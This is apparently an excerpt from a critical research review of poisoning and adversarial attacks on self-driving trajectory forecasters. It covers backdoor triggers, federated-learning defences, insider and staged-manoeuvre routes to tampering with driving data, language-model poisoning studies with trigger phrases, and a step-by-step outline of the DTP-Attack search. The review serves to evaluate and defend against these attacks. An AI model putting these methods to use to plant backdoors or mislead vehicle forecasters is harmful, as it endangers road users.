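The paper gives no unit for its scores, but they are most plausibly in metres. The network predicts each coordinate as a fraction of the point's distance along the road, and the software multiplies the fraction by that distance. If Viala Bellander and Ghafir had scored the fractions, three coordinates between 0 and 1 could produce an error of at most about 3, so even the unpoisoned network would have been almost as wrong as possible. They also give the distances and quote the errors of similar networks in metres.

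On this reading, the square added 0.33 m of error per point, averaged over all 17 points. The attacker altered only five of them. If the whole increase fell on those five, it would be

0.33 × 17 / 5 ≈ 1.1 m per point.

A sideways error of 1.1 m at a distance of 130 m corresponds to a change of direction of about half a degree. It is also below the 1.85 m threshold that Zhang and colleagues used for a likely effect on driving.

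The 0.33 m increase in average error is only a minimum for how far the square moved the predictions on average, because the error can't rise by more than the prediction moves. The average movement could be several times larger, since a shift that increases some errors can reduce others. Suppose the network normally predicts a path 3 m too far left in one image and 3 m too far right in another. If the square shifts both predictions 2 m to the right, the errors become 1 m and 5 m, and the average stays at 3 m.

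The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An extra 1.1 m on the altered points in every image would give the same average as an extra 11 m in one image out of ten, and the second would be far more alarming.

Some of the increase may be unrelated to steering, because the score includes errors in height. Viala Bellander and Ghafir show an image in which one model's path looks worse from above but has the lower error, because the model estimated the road's slope more accurately. They note that a small slope error becomes a large error at distant points, which are the ones the attacker altered.

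The backdoor score could understate the final model's response if the researchers averaged it over the last ten rounds, as they did the training score. They plotted one successful attack against LFR, and in it the error on images with the square rose towards the end of training.

### The missing control

A red square could also raise the error of an unpoisoned network. It hides part of the image, and a randomly placed square will sometimes cover the road. Even against the sky, the square is an object that was absent from the network's training data. The paper reports no test of the same squares on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.33 m comes from the backdoor.

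The vehicle-network study with ten poisoned cars shows how much this test can matter. Its trigger was a false position in a radio message, and the researchers also tried it on a classifier trained on clean data. That classifier mistook about 27% of malicious messages for harmless ones without the trigger, but only 1.5% with it. The trigger alone made malicious messages much easier to detect, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

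In Garg and colleagues' table, adding the square raised the error of the Multi-Krum models by only 0.06 m. These models have the same design as the others and saw the same kind of images, so their error should have risen by more if hiding part of the picture accounted for most of the 0.33 m. The square itself is therefore probably not the main cause. This evidence is indirect, though, and the 0.06 m is only one average over five runs. A shift in the path can also leave the error unchanged.

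The researchers also present heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence the network most. In an ordinary image this is the road, but after they add a red square in the top left corner, it is that corner. They treat this as a sign of the backdoor, but an unpoisoned network might also react to a bright red square in a street scene, and the paper does not include a heat map from an unpoisoned network.

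### Did any of the defences work?

The paper contradicts itself on whether the defences work. In the results, it calls Loss Defense and LossFusion effective, with differences of 0.19 and 0.20. But the discussion says the attack evades all the defences, and the conclusion repeats that none countered it effectively. PCA Defence scored 0.21, almost the same as LossFusion, but the paper never calls it effective.

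These rules are likely to fail. The server's images do not contain the square, so Loss Defense and LFR never measure the backdoor's effect. The rules that flag unusual updates may miss a malicious car's update because 70% of the car's images are unaltered, which makes its update resemble an honest one.

Loss Defense could still have helped a little. A malicious car trains on 42 unaltered images and an honest one on 60, so the malicious model may do slightly worse on the server's images. Loss Defense removes four of the ten cars in each round. If it chose them at random, a malicious update would survive 60% of the time but would then make up a sixth of the average instead of a tenth, so its average influence would be the same as without a defence. If the fall from 0.33 to 0.19 is real, Loss Defense must have removed malicious cars more often than chance. Garg and colleagues do not report how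 often it removed them, and Lian and colleagues recommend including that figure in any test of a defence.

Multi-Krum is the hardest case to interpret. It had by far the smallest difference, but the researchers looked at the predicted paths and found that they still followed the attacker's plan when the square was present. They also object that Multi-Krum's training score is large, but this objection is weak because the score of 3.24 is only 0.05 above that of plain averaging and slightly below that of PCA Defence.

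Their visual check is more important, though they do not say how many images they examined. The bend may have been small or rare, or it may have corrected some errors while causing others. In any of these cases, a defence could score well in the table and still let the backdoor through.

Lian and colleagues' experiments suggest that Multi-Krum gives some protection. They tested the same two rules on a classifier for small colour photographs, with four attackers among 100 participants. Multi-Krum accepted about 5% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 9% of the time. FLTrust accepted about 64%, and the backdoor worked 21% of the time. Multi-Krum also did better than FLTrust in Garg and colleagues' test. But an attack on a classifier succeeds only if the answer changes completely, whereas a predicted path can change by any amount.

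### The photograph from Singapore

Garg and colleagues also tried the trigger outside the dataset. They took a photograph of a road in Singapore in which a person displays the pattern on a computer screen, then made a second version with the person edited out. The poisoned model predicted a reasonable path for the edited version, but for the original it predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction.

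The picture with the trigger is the real photograph, so the camera captured the square and nobody had to insert it digitally. The model had also been trained with LossFusion, one of the two defences the paper calls effective, which supports the paper's later statement that none of the defences worked.

However, the editing removed the person, the computer and the square together, so any of them could have changed the prediction. A network trained on human driving might well steer around somebody standing near the road. A photograph of the same person with a blank screen would have separated the square's effect from the others. The test also covers only one scene, and no car drove past the screen while its view of the square changed.

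### What the Zenseact data can show

The Zenseact Open Dataset is well suited to measuring path errors because it covers varied European roads and records paths precisely. An attack that works across all these images is more convincing than one that works on a few chosen streets.

The experiment can't show whether the car would crash, because Garg and colleagues used images of separate moments, and the recorded car kept to its original path whatever the network predicted. The images therefore can't show how a planner would have reacted to the bend or whether the next prediction would have corrected it. The experiment also provides no evidence about forecasts of other vehicles.

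Even the path error can mislead at junctions, because the data contains only the path the driver chose. A right turn predicted because of the trigger would count as a large error if the driver went straight and a small one if the driver also turned right.

A better test would measure the sideways error on the last five points, since the attack is meant to change those. It would do so for a poisoned and an unpoisoned model, with and without the square. If P₁ and P₀ are the poisoned model's errors with and without the square, and C₁ and C₀ are the unpoisoned model's, the effect of the backdoor on the error is

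(P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

For example, if the square raised the overall error of an unpoisoned model by 0.10 m, only 0.23 m of the reported 0.33 m would come from the backdoor. The estimate for each altered point would then fall from 1.1 m to about 0.8 m.

The researchers would also need to record how far the square moves each prediction to the right, because errors can cancel out when the model is already inaccurate. Reporting the share of images in which the end of the path moves by more than half a lane would distinguish a small bend in every image from a large bend in a few.

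This test would have taken little computing time. Garg and colleagues had already run the same training ten times without attackers, so if they had kept those models, they could have shown them the squares. If they hadn't, each new run would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of the Off-Track Attack.

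## How much data or how many vehicles an attacker would need to control

In the main experiments described so far, the attacker altered at least 5% of the training scenes or controlled 10% of the cars. At a large company, that would mean a great many scenes or cars. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasters that Waymo trained on 541 million examples, 5% of which is about 27 million.

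But an attacker may not need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. In language models, a few hundred poisoned documents can create a backdoor even when the amount of clean text grows twentyfold. No known study has tested whether trajectory prediction models behave the same way. If they do, poisoning a very large dataset would be much easier than the percentages suggest.

### Who could alter the recordings

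Waymo built its dataset from its own cars. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled nearly 6 million runs, all driven by hand by a safety driver, and took 30-second segments from them, with some filtering and deduplication. An outsider can't upload a file to a collection like this, but an employee with permission to change stored files might be able to alter it, depending on the company's internal controls.

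Outsiders can still influence what the cars record. Waymo's forecasters learn to predict eight road users at a time, including other vehicles, so anyone who drives near a car that is collecting data may end up in the training set. Two drivers could stage a trigger and a response, and checking the data against the camera and lidar recordings would not expose them.

Tesla also collects video clips from customers' cars, but only in limited scenarios and only if the customer opts in to "Fleet Learning", according to its *Data Provision Disclosure*. A customer who tampered with a car would therefore have little control over how many clips it contributed, and would have to fake convincing video instead of editing a list of coordinates. Tesla's test cars also send images and video to the company's servers, and Tesla uses them to study the movement of objects, among other things, according to its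 *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* cites a source, Green, who says the cars delete their recorded snapshots and trip logs after uploading them. If so, Tesla could not check a suspicious upload against the car's own copy. The trip logs would be of limited use to someone attacking a forecaster, because Green says they record the car's own position and speed and does not mention surrounding traffic.

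Many people may handle the recordings after they arrive. According to a Reuters report in The National, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), Tesla had employed hundreds of people since about 2016, in Africa and later in the United States, to label pedestrians, street signs and other objects. They had access to thousands of videos or images. An annotator who draws the boxes around a vehicle could change its recorded path by shifting them slightly from frame to frame, though permission to view recordings would not be enough to do this.

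If software labels the data, an attacker would have to change the software or the recordings it processes. Probably fewer people could do this, but one change to the software could alter millions of scenes.

Anyone can download a public dataset such as nuScenes, alter it and publish the altered copy under the same name. A developer can guard against this by downloading from the original publisher and comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. These steps don't protect against errors or tampering in the original.

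An attacker can most easily contribute false data to services that collect journeys from the public. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* that any malicious user of such a service could send poisoned data, and give the example of Google Maps users who share their movements. They simulated an attack on a lane-change detector and assumed that the attacker knew the model and all its training data. Journeys from phones are a poor substitute for a self-driving car's recordings because they leave out everyone who doesn't share their movements.

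### What 5% means in a large dataset

The table shows how many scenes an attacker would have to alter to reach 5% of each dataset. The last column shows what share the 1,600 altered nuScenes scenes would make up if the attacker added no more as the dataset grew.

| Training data | Examples | 5% of them | Share that 1,600 would make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,186 | about 1,600 | 5% |
| Argoverse | 205,942 | about 10,300 | 0.8% |
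| A hypothetical company log | 100 million | 5 million | 0.0016% |
| Waymo's dataset | 541 million | about 27 million | 0.0003% |

The experiments on forecasters do not show whether the share of poisoned scenes or their number matters. Messaoud and colleagues changed the poisoning rate but kept the dataset the same size, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned scenes. The same is true of *BadDreamer*, where the attack on a video model became much stronger when the rate rose from 2.5% to 5%. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), altering 2.31% of the data was enough to control a model trained to copy recorded actions, but that result is also a percentage.

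Counting examples can also overstate the work involved, because one recording may produce several. Each of Waymo's examples is a 16-second window, with 5 seconds of history and 11 seconds of future, cut from a 30-second segment. A new window starts every 1.5 seconds, and the 59.8 million segments yielded 541 million examples, or about nine each. An employee could therefore change 1,600 examples by altering about 180 whole segments, which is an hour and a half of driving.

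A staged manoeuvre would appear in fewer examples than that. If the braking lasts two seconds, it fits completely inside a five-second history for only three seconds, which covers about two windows. The attackers would therefore have to perform the manoeuvre about 800 times near cars that were collecting data, and they might lose some of those examples when the company removed duplicates. This effort would be large and conspicuous, but much smaller than producing 27 million examples.

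### Would a fixed number be enough?

The evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes mainly from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

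Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training text of models of different sizes. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

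The number of poisoned examples needed varies by task. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden commands in language models that operate software tools, found that no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. The study varied the amount of clean data only by a factor of four, so it is weaker evidence that the number stays constant in a very large dataset.

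There are some reasons to expect a similar result for forecasters. Waymo's forecaster works much like a language model, building a path from a fixed vocabulary of small movements and predicting each from the ones before. Small amounts of poisoned data have also affected a model that controls a physical machine. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), three poisoned recordings were enough to stop a robot arm from doing its task when a trigger word was present. Each recording covers a whole attempt at the task, though, so the three contain far more than three moments of bad behaviour.

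The main reason for doubt is that ordinary traffic may contain the trigger. An attacker targeting a language model can choose a phrase that never occurs in normal text, but cars often brake behind other cars. Suppose one clean scene in 10,000 contains the attacker's manoeuvre. nuScenes would then have about three such scenes against 1,600 poisoned ones, and the forecaster would very likely learn the false response. Waymo's dataset would have about 54,000, so the poisoned scenes would make up only 3% of those with the trigger. A well-trained forecaster might still include the false path among its candidates, but assign it a probability of about 3%.

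On this reasoning, an attacker using a common trigger would need more poisoned scenes as the dataset grew, but might not if the trigger was extremely rare. Messaoud and colleagues' forecaster learned a rare speed pattern better than ordinary braking, but the rare pattern was identical every time, which may have made it easier to learn. A rare pattern is harder to drive, however, and may look odd to a reviewer.

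Researchers could use public data to test whether a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned scenes or on their share of the training set. They could train forecasters on the same 1,600 poisoned Argoverse scenes plus 30,000, 60,000, 120,000 and then all of the available clean scenes. If the backdoor worked equally well each time, the number would matter more than the share. Repeating the test with a common and a rare trigger would show whether clean scenes dilute the attack. Starting with a poisoning rate below 5% would also help, as that is the lowest rate for which Pourkeshavarz and colleagues and Messaoud and colleagues reported results.

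Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple backdoors, so even for language models they do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. A carmaker that regularly retrained its forecaster on new, clean recordings might therefore also weaken a backdoor.

### Synthetic data can spread the damage

Companies can enlarge a dataset by augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones. Some researchers have suggested that this dilutes poisoned data, because the generated examples tend to reflect what most of the originals share. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, found the opposite in a test on three-dimensional shapes.

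In the experiment, the attacker damaged some of the training objects in one class by randomly deleting half of each one's points. In one version, a classifier trained directly on the damaged and undamaged objects. In the other, a generative network learned from the same objects and produced new ones for the classifier to train on. Both training sets were the same size. The attack success rate below is the increase in missed objects, as a percentage of all test objects.

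| Damaged training objects | Success rate without augmentation | Success rate with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

These percentages understate the effect because only half of the 600 test objects belonged to the class under attack. 17.6% of the total is about 106 objects, or 35% of that class. The paper's other accuracy figures are consistent with this interpretation.

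Augmentation probably made the attack stronger because the generative network learned from damaged and undamaged objects together, so the damage could affect any object the network produced. The researchers say augmentation can increase the number of poisoned examples, but they measured the classifier's errors and did not count damaged objects.

The study concerns perception, not forecasting. Although its title mentions connected and autonomous vehicles, the objects came from ModelNet, a public collection of computer-designed shapes, and the classifier had only two classes. The attack also reduced the classifier's overall performance instead of creating a backdoor. A forecaster could face a similar problem if a company used poisoned recordings to generate new traffic scenes, but that would need its own test. It also seems unlikely that an attacker could poison 40% of a company's driving data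 without anyone noticing.

### How many cars could an attacker control?

For federated learning, the strongest challenge to the usual assumptions comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that studies of untargeted attacks typically let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the participants, which makes no sense for a large system. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones.

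The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only poison a device's data. They put the limit at 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and write their own updates, because breaking in is more expensive and harder to hide. They add that an insider with access to a much larger share could probably take over the server, and so would not need to poison updates.

Chellapandi and colleagues report that researchers have explored using federated learning for trajectory prediction. The next table considers a hypothetical fleet of a million cars. It compares the share of malicious cars in the Zenseact experiment, four out of 40, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits. The server picks ten cars in each of 30 rounds, as in the Zenseact experiment.

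| Malicious share | Malicious cars in the fleet | Expected malicious updates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 30 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.03 | 3% |

With 100 malicious cars, most training runs of this length would include no malicious updates. A company that kept training for 10,000 rounds would still receive about ten. Plain averaging is therefore unsafe even with these smaller shares of malicious cars, because it puts no limit on the damage one malicious update can do.

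Shejwalkar and colleagues' own results support this caution. They trained classifiers with plain averaging and measured accuracy under the strongest attacks they had.

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of devices poison their data | 0.01% of devices falsify their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

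The researchers call plain averaging highly robust based on these figures. But elsewhere in the paper they call a drop from 85% to 78–82% significant for a commercial system, and two results in the last column are worse than that.

Their case is much stronger for systems with a simple defence. With 1% of devices malicious, robust aggregation kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most tests. Norm bounding, one of the rules they recommend, has the server shrink any update above a set size. The Zenseact experiment did not include this rule, which might do little against FLStealth because that attack is designed to keep its changes small.

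These results also do not cover backdoors, since Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that make a model worse in general.

Buying many cars for an attack would cost far more than buying the same number of cheap phones. However, thousands of cars may run the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them. An attacker who controlled that many cars would probably have more direct ways to cause harm than influencing a future forecaster.

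It is unclear whether any carmaker trains a deployed forecaster by federated learning. Waymo's researchers trained on one pooled dataset, and according to Tesla's documents, its cars send recordings to the company. For companies that collect data centrally, tampering with stored recordings is a more relevant threat than malicious model updates.

### What the vehicle rules require

In the European Union, Japan and other places that use type approval, an authority has to approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Two United Nations regulations from 2020 set the main security requirements for type approval.

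UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks during development, production and use, including risks from suppliers. Poisoned training data can fall under this duty, but the regulation does not set a maximum poisoning rate or prescribe a test for backdoors. Its listed threats include software that someone manipulated before an otherwise intact update process. The listed countermeasure is a secure update procedure, which would not detect a backdoor that the model learned in training.

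UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, track software versions and assess whether an update affects safety or the vehicle's approval. A new version of a forecaster would normally reach the car in such an update.

Two standards give companies more detailed guidance. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life and divide security work between manufacturers and suppliers. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to prepare and check datasets. Neither standard is a law, but a company can use them to show an authority how it manages these risks.

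The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about poisoning. It requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. But most of the Act, including this requirement, does not apply directly to AI covered by the EU's vehicle type-approval laws. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

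### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a car check where an update came from. The company calculates a short code from the update file and signs that code with a secret key. The car verifies the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the file since the company signed it, or signed it with a different key.

Signing the forecaster protects against an attacker who replaces it on its way to the car. It does not help if the forecaster learned a backdoor during training, because the company would sign the poisoned model and every car would accept it as genuine. The same limit applies to federated learning, where a signature on an update can identify the car that sent it but not whether the update was poisoned.

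To check the model for a backdoor, the company has to examine the model's training data and behaviour, and the defences tested so far can miss one. If the company digitally signs each batch of recordings when it arrives, it can detect later changes to the tracks or maps and narrow down who might have made them. A staged manoeuvre would pass this check because it would already be in the recording when the company signed it.

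## Misleading an untampered forecaster through what it observes

A forecaster trained on clean data still bases its predictions on the motion it observes, and the driver of a nearby car controls part of that motion. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues searched for small changes to a vehicle's recent path that would maximize an untampered forecaster's error. The changes they found more than doubled the error on average.

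Later researchers questioned how much of that error is real, because some altered paths require impossible accelerations and others leave the car unable to follow the future path that the study treats as correct. Researchers at TU Delft designed a stricter attack that addresses both problems. In a simulated left turn, altering positions freely raised one forecaster's ADE from 0.115 m to about 4 m, while the stricter attack raised it only to between 0.2 and 0.6 m. On recordings from German roundabouts, the stricter attack still raised the same forecaster's error to about 5 m.

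### How a small shift becomes a large error

Suppose the van in the left lane drives at a steady 10 m/s and the forecaster receives its position every half second, as on nuScenes. The last two positions are 5 m apart. If the van is 0.2 m further back at the last position, the gap is 4.8 m and the van appears to travel at 9.6 m/s. A crude forecaster that extrapolates from the latest speed would then put the van 0.2 + 0.4·t metres too far back after t seconds, or 2.6 m after six seconds. If the previous position is also 0.2 m too far forward, the speed error doubles and the error after six seconds grows to 5 m.

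Neural forecasters use more of the history than this, but they also have to infer speed and direction from a few points. An attacker can therefore cause a large error with a change that another driver would hardly notice.

### Searching for the worst path

Zhang and colleagues start with a vehicle's normal path and shift its position slightly at each observed moment. Let H be the observed history, Δ the list of shifts and F the recorded future. The search looks for the Δ that maximises

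error( forecast from H + Δ, F ).

The attacker can choose ADE, FDE or the average deviation in one direction, such as toward the rear to make the van appear to brake.

Two limits keep the altered path close to normal driving. No position may move by more than 1 m, so a centred car stays in its lane. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a shift breaks either limit, the software multiplies all of Δ by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brings the path back within both.

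In the white-box version, the attacker starts from a random Δ, calculates how each shift affects the error, adjusts Δ accordingly and repeats this up to 100 times. The black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate values of Δ move around the allowed range, guided by the best results so far. The two versions did about equally well on Apolloscape, a dataset of city driving. Each history in Apolloscape has six positions with two coordinates each, so the attacker chooses only twelve numbers.

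On a real road, the attacker would have to compute the path before driving it, without knowing how the surrounding traffic would move. The researchers simulated this in 75 scenes by giving the attacker predicted paths for the other vehicles instead of the true ones, and the attack kept 95% of its effect. In another test, removing half or all of the other vehicles made no clear difference, so the forecast under attack depends mostly on the altered path. The attacker would still have to follow that path exactly, which the researchers suggest doing by controlling the car with software.

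### Results for ten pairs of forecaster and dataset

The researchers tested three forecasters on three datasets: Apolloscape, nuScenes and NGSIM, which covers highways. They also tested a version of Trajectron++ that uses a map, but only on nuScenes because the other two datasets don't provide maps. The table shows the white-box results for 100 scenes per dataset, with the percentage rise calculated from the two error columns.

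| Forecaster | Dataset | ADE before (m) | ADE under attack (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 | 7.14 | 262% |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 | 9.24 | 27% |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 | 8.32 | 52% |
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 | 5.64 | 138% |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 | 7.05 | 30% |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 | 7.83 | 48% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 | 7.11 | 443% |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 | 9.64 | 317% |
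| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 | 8.73 | 64% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 | 6.81 | 153% |

The paper reports an average rise of 167% in ADE and 150% in FDE, slightly more than its table implies. The increases vary widely. They are largest in percentage terms where the forecaster was most accurate to begin with, partly because the same added error is a larger percentage of a smaller original error. According to the paper, 62% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than 1.85 m on average, the distance at which Zhang and colleagues expect a real effect on driving.

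Accuracy on normal traffic was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ had a much lower error than FQA before the attack but a higher error during it. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so altering earlier ones has little effect on its forecast. Trajectron++ also uses features such as speed, calculated from all the positions, so the attacker can affect its forecast in more ways.

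The altered car may accelerate or brake at up to 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes, which is ordinary driving, but at up to 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A real car might manage a path near the Apolloscape limit, but it would not look much like normal traffic.

This matters because the researchers used Apolloscape for most of their further tests. In one, they allowed each position to move by at most 0.2 m, and ADE still rose by 86%. In another, the attacker had to keep the forecast wrong for three seconds, and ADE rose by 142%, compared with 239% for a single forecast. The share of deviations above 1.85 m fell from 54% to 22%. A longer attack is harder because each position appears in several successive histories, and the shift that does the most harm in one may do little in the next.

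The researchers also tested paths designed against one forecaster on another. About 90% of these paths increased the second forecaster's error, but often by much less than the first's. On paths designed for other models, Trajectron++'s error was about 16% of the target model's error on the same paths, and FQA's was 61% to 65%. The attack is therefore less reliable when the attacker has to guess which forecaster a car uses.

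### Altering acceleration and steering

A car's position at one moment limits where it can be at the next, but a search that shifts each position separately has to enforce this afterwards. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are three successive positions along a straight road and Δt is the time between them, the acceleration is roughly

(p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁) / Δt².

Moving only the middle of three consecutive positions by 0.1 m changes the acceleration by 0.2/Δt². This is a gentle 0.8 m/s² when the positions are half a second apart, but 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, when they are a tenth of a second apart. On densely sampled paths, the search can therefore use jumps that no car could make.

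*AdvDO* avoided this problem in 2022 by altering the car's acceleration and curvature instead of its positions. Hagenus's 2024 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, points out that this also lets the attacker limit how far each control input departs from the driver's original input. The disadvantage is that small changes add up, so an extra 0.5 m/s² of acceleration held for two seconds moves the car one metre further.

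Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, point out that the altered path in *AdvDO* can drift from the original and then fail to connect with the car's recorded future. Their attack first shifts positions by up to 1 m to find a path that misleads the forecaster, even if no car could drive it. A simulated driver then follows that path by steering towards a point some distance ahead, with a limit on how quickly the steering can change. The resulting path ends at the first recorded future position.

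SA-Attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% for GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape. Yin and colleagues seem to have averaged the errors before calculating the rise, so the 120% is probably not directly comparable with the 167% in Zhang and colleagues' study. Averaging the errors first gives a rise of about 97% for the ten pairs in the table above.

The new paths are also gentler, with acceleration that never exceeded 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the paths from the older search exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues treat as the usual limit of an ordinary car. SA-Attack still requires white-box access.

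### DTP-Attack: learning from yes or no

Members of the same group later removed that requirement. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, published in March 2026, give the attacker a single piece of information after each trial: whether the forecast was wrong enough. The attacker first sets a goal, such as shifting the forecast by an average of 2 m to the left. The search then works as follows:

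1. It tries random altered paths until one meets the goal. This path may be far from the original.
2. It moves that path towards the original until it is close to the point where the attack would fail.
3. It takes a random step that keeps the path at roughly the same distance from the original.
4. It takes another step towards the original. If the answer changes to no, it tries a smaller step.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can get no closer.

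DTP-Attack is designed to find the smallest change to the observed path that causes a set prediction error, whereas earlier attacks were designed to find the largest error that a change of fixed size could cause. In one example, the attack began with an altered path 9.48 m from the original and reduced that distance to 1.20 m after 24 queries and 0.29 m after 2,007. In the main tests, the researchers allowed 1,000 queries per scene.

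They measured success in two tests. In the first, the attacker had to fake a manoeuvre by shifting the forecast 2 m to one side, or 3 m forwards or backwards, along a path that a vehicle could drive. In the second, the attacker tried to increase ADE or FDE. The last column shows the average size of the changes in the second test.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Faked manoeuvres that succeeded | ADE before (m) | ADE under attack (m) | Average change (m) |
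|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 | 8.27 | 0.21 |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 | 4.68 | 0.29 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 | 8.15 | 0.12 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 | 4.23 | 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 | 4.05 | 0.45 |

The attack multiplied average displacement error (ADE) by 1.9 to 4.2, but these factors largely depend on the goals the researchers chose. The goal was an ADE above 7.5 m on nuScenes and above 3.5 m on Apolloscape, and the search is designed to stop close to it. Trajectron++ has the highest factor on Apolloscape because its normal error there is only 1 m.

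The version with a map does not fit this pattern, because its average error under attack was 4.05 m, well below the stated goal of 7.5 m. Either the attack often failed or the researchers used a lower goal without saying so. The map clearly helped in the manoeuvre test, where it cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 41%.

The paper describes the changes as below 0.45 m, but that figure is the highest of five averages, so individual positions may have moved further. The paper also calls the measure a mean squared error, which should be in square metres. If the researchers took no square root, 0.45 would correspond to a typical shift of about 0.67 m. The abstract gives the figure alongside the faked manoeuvres, but the results table lists sizes only for the attacks on ADE and FDE.

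Li and colleagues present yes-or-no feedback as realistic because the attacker doesn't need to know how the forecaster works. But each answer requires comparing the forecast with the vehicle's true future. A driver on the road cannot see another car's forecast, and the true future has not happened yet. The driver might treat sudden braking by the ego vehicle as a yes, but could not replay the same traffic scene 1,000 times. In practice, the attacker would have to run the search in advance on a copy of the forecaster or on a surrogate model, and Li and colleagues do not test how well the resulting paths work against a different model.

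The comparison with other black-box attacks is also less convincing than it looks. DTP-Attack outperformed the particle swarm method from 2022, but the researchers ran DTP-Attack first and then limited the other attacks to changes of the size it had found. They also tested forecasters that were old by 2026, GRIP++ from 2019 and Trajectron++ from 2020, so the results provide little evidence about the forecasters that companies use now.

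### Could the car still follow the recorded future?

All these studies compare the forecast with the path the car took after its original, unaltered motion. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) object in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* that, once its earlier motion is altered, the car may no longer be able to follow that later path.

An attacker might want the forecaster to predict that a car will go straight when it is about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. The search finds a change to the car's motion before the turn that produces this forecast, perhaps a higher speed. If the car is now going too fast to turn, it will go straight, and the forecast is correct. The study still records a large error because it compares the forecast with the original recording, in which the car turned left.

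This objection applies to some studies more than others. Zhang and colleagues included three recorded future positions when they checked the speed and acceleration of an altered path, and SA-Attack steers the altered path back to the recorded future. Both measures help keep that future reachable, although the Apolloscape limits allow very hard braking to reach it. The search in DTP-Attack doesn't check whether the recorded future is still reachable.

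A forecast that doesn't match the recorded future can also be reasonable even if that future is still reachable. If the van slows down a little, a forecaster should probably expect it to continue more slowly. If the driver then speeds up again, the forecast will be wrong, but a human observer might have made the same mistake.

Schumann and colleagues keep the future path reachable by altering the acceleration and curvature of both the past and future paths. The acceleration can change by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. Each past position must stay within 0.9 m of the recorded one, and the future path within 0.9 m of the recorded route. The search enforces these distance limits by adding a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres, which grows without limit as d approaches 0.9.

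They tested this on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator, with the ego vehicle approaching from the opposite direction. The forecaster was Trajectron++, which observed 1.2 seconds of motion and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows the results for the version of each attack that keeps every past position close to the recorded one at the same moment.

| What the attacker altered | Error the attacker tried to raise | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
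|---|---|---|---|
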